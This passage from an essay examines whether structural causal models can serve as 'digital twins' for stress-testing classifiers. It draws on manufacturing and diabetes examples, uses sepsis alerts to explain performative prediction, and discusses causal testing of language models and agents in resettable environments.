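The plastic-moulding study by Paldino and colleagues used real production data. A classifier judged whether the plastic had dried long enough in production runs with a new material or mould. The researchers rescaled the old measurements to match the new run's averages and spreads, which usually improved the classifier. They also tried restricting its inputs to the causes and effects of drying time in the discovered graph, plus the other causes of those effects.

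Causal discovery helped inconsistently. In one run, this selection gave the best results without any rescaling, but in another it made the classifier worse on its own and worked best when combined with rescaling. The engineers' knowledge was perhaps more valuable, because it showed that several arrows were wrong. Few people could check the arrows between 23 survey answers in the same way.

Time series from a single patient are another intermediate case. *A Proof-of-Concept Simulation-Driven Digital Twin Framework for Decision-Aware Diabetes Modeling* (2026) combines a neural network that predicts a patient's glucose over time with a causal graph of food, exercise, insulin and glucose. A user can change the diet or treatment and see the predicted peak in glucose. The graph is meant to keep these simulations physiologically plausible, but it constrains only the direction of effects, not how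 much a given meal raises a given patient's glucose.

Chen and colleagues find that causal explanations in industrial digital twins remain mostly a product of analysis, with only a weak connection to real-time decisions, and that engineers lack methods for turning them into actions, validation or updates. Chen and colleagues expect causal models to help engineers diagnose faults and judge how a proposed action would change an outcome. Stress-testing before deployment is a more modest use, because an analyst has days rather than milliseconds to interpret the result.

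### Does the name help?

The best argument for calling an SCM a digital twin is that the name encourages maintenance. The National Academies value the notion of a digital twin because it gives the virtual representation an identity, and so makes it an asset worth investing in alongside the real system. A hospital that thinks of its SCM as a twin may assign someone to refit it and record where it has failed, whereas an analyst's script for a one-off simulation is easier to forget.

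The name "digital twin" suggests a close resemblance to a real system and a live connection with it. The Academies state that a digital twin is more than simulation and modelling, and they report a widespread view that publicity about digital twins outweighs the evidence of success. Someone who reads only the title of Lafrance and colleagues' paper could reasonably expect a simulator that follows its real counterpart over time. Lafrance and colleagues correct this impression in the text, but managers who buy a "digital twin" may never see such a correction.

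"Causal simulator" would be a more accurate name for what Lafrance and colleagues built. The change would not affect the stress test, since Pearl's calculus of interventions works the same under either name. People who keep the term "digital twin" should at least say when the model was last fitted and what, if anything, flows back from it to the real system.

### When a classifier changes its own data

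Engineering twins normally include the decisions that affect the machine, as $u_k$ in the equation above. A twin built from old records usually lacks the effects of the classifier under test, because the classifier was not in use when the data were collected. A classifier's predictions can change the outcomes they are about, which is called *performative prediction*. For instance, loan applicants may change their behaviour to get a better score, and doctors may prevent an illness because a program predicted it.

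Suppose half of a group of patients develop sepsis without early treatment, but only 20% do when an alert leads to early treatment. A stress test on a twin fitted to records from before the alerts were in use would put their precision at 50%. Once the hospital starts using the alerts, their measured precision falls to 20% because the treatment they prompt prevents some cases of sepsis.

Retraining can make matters worse. Suppose the hospital issues an alert whenever the estimated risk is above 30%, and re-estimates the risk every month from the previous month's records.

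| Month | Estimated risk | Alert | Patients who develop sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Yes | 20% |
| 2 | 20% | No | 50% |
| 3 | 50% | Yes | 20% |
| 4 | 20% | No | 50% |

The estimates correctly summarize each month's records, yet every other month the patients go without treatment they need. The National Academies warn of similar instabilities in engineering, where a twin and its physical counterpart influence each other.

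An SCM can represent the problem if the tester adds the alert as a variable, with arrows from the patient's measurements to the alert and from the alert to the outcome. Giving each month its own copy of the variables avoids loops. The relevant risk is then the chance of sepsis under $do(\text{alert} = 0)$, which stays at 50%, so the hospital should keep issuing alerts.

The equation for the alert is the only mechanism the tester knows exactly, because it is the classifier itself. The classifier uses only the recorded measurements, so nothing hidden can explain why one of two patients with the same measurements got an alert and the other didn't. In fact, such patients either all get an alert or all go without, so records from after deployment can't show what would have happened to them otherwise. To estimate that, the hospital needs records from before the alerts began, if little else has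 changed since, or from wards that don't use them yet.

Before deployment, there are no records of how doctors respond to the alerts. The tester can try several assumptions about their response, or the hospital can introduce the alerts in a few randomly chosen wards. Engineers have not solved this problem in general either. Chen and colleagues list monitoring with feedback influenced by the twin's own decisions as an open research question.

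### Language models and agents

Everyone who uses the survey can agree on its 23 columns. Requests to a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce new text, have no fixed set of variables. One tester might describe a request by its topic, length and language, and another by the user's expertise and urgency. These descriptions lead to different graphs, and both may omit the feature that makes the model fail.

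Machines, too, have lists of variables that change as engineers add or remove sensors. Chen and colleagues suggest simulators that accept any number of measurements, each with a description of its meaning, location or units. This works for sensors because a new sensor comes with a specification, whereas a new kind of request to a machine-learning system does not.

A tester could borrow the approach of deep SCMs for images, putting a few named attributes in the graph and using a neural network to write the text. Changing one attribute might unintentionally alter others, as with the edited photographs. The tester would also have less data to check the results against, because few services record how urgent a request was, whereas a hospital records which scanner took an X-ray.

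An *agent* is a language model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a file system. Each action changes what the agent encounters next, so the feedback problem arises within a single task. But if the agent works in a closed software environment, the tester has some of the engineer's advantages. The tester can save the complete state of the environment, remove one file, and run the agent again from the same point. This is an intervention on the real environment, so it needs no fitted twin. The tester loses this advantage when the agent deals with people or with websites that the tester can't reset.

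Language models can also serve as the simulator. Laudy mentions a large study by Peng and colleagues in which models imitating individual people predicted their behaviour with an accuracy of about 0.75. For a stress test, such a model would also have to predict how people's answers change when one mechanism changes. Laudy calls getting causal paths right an extremely demanding requirement for simulators that learned from observed patterns. A model could reach the same accuracy by learning that people who report interference with their work tend to seek treatment, and still be wrong about what they would do if that interference were removed.
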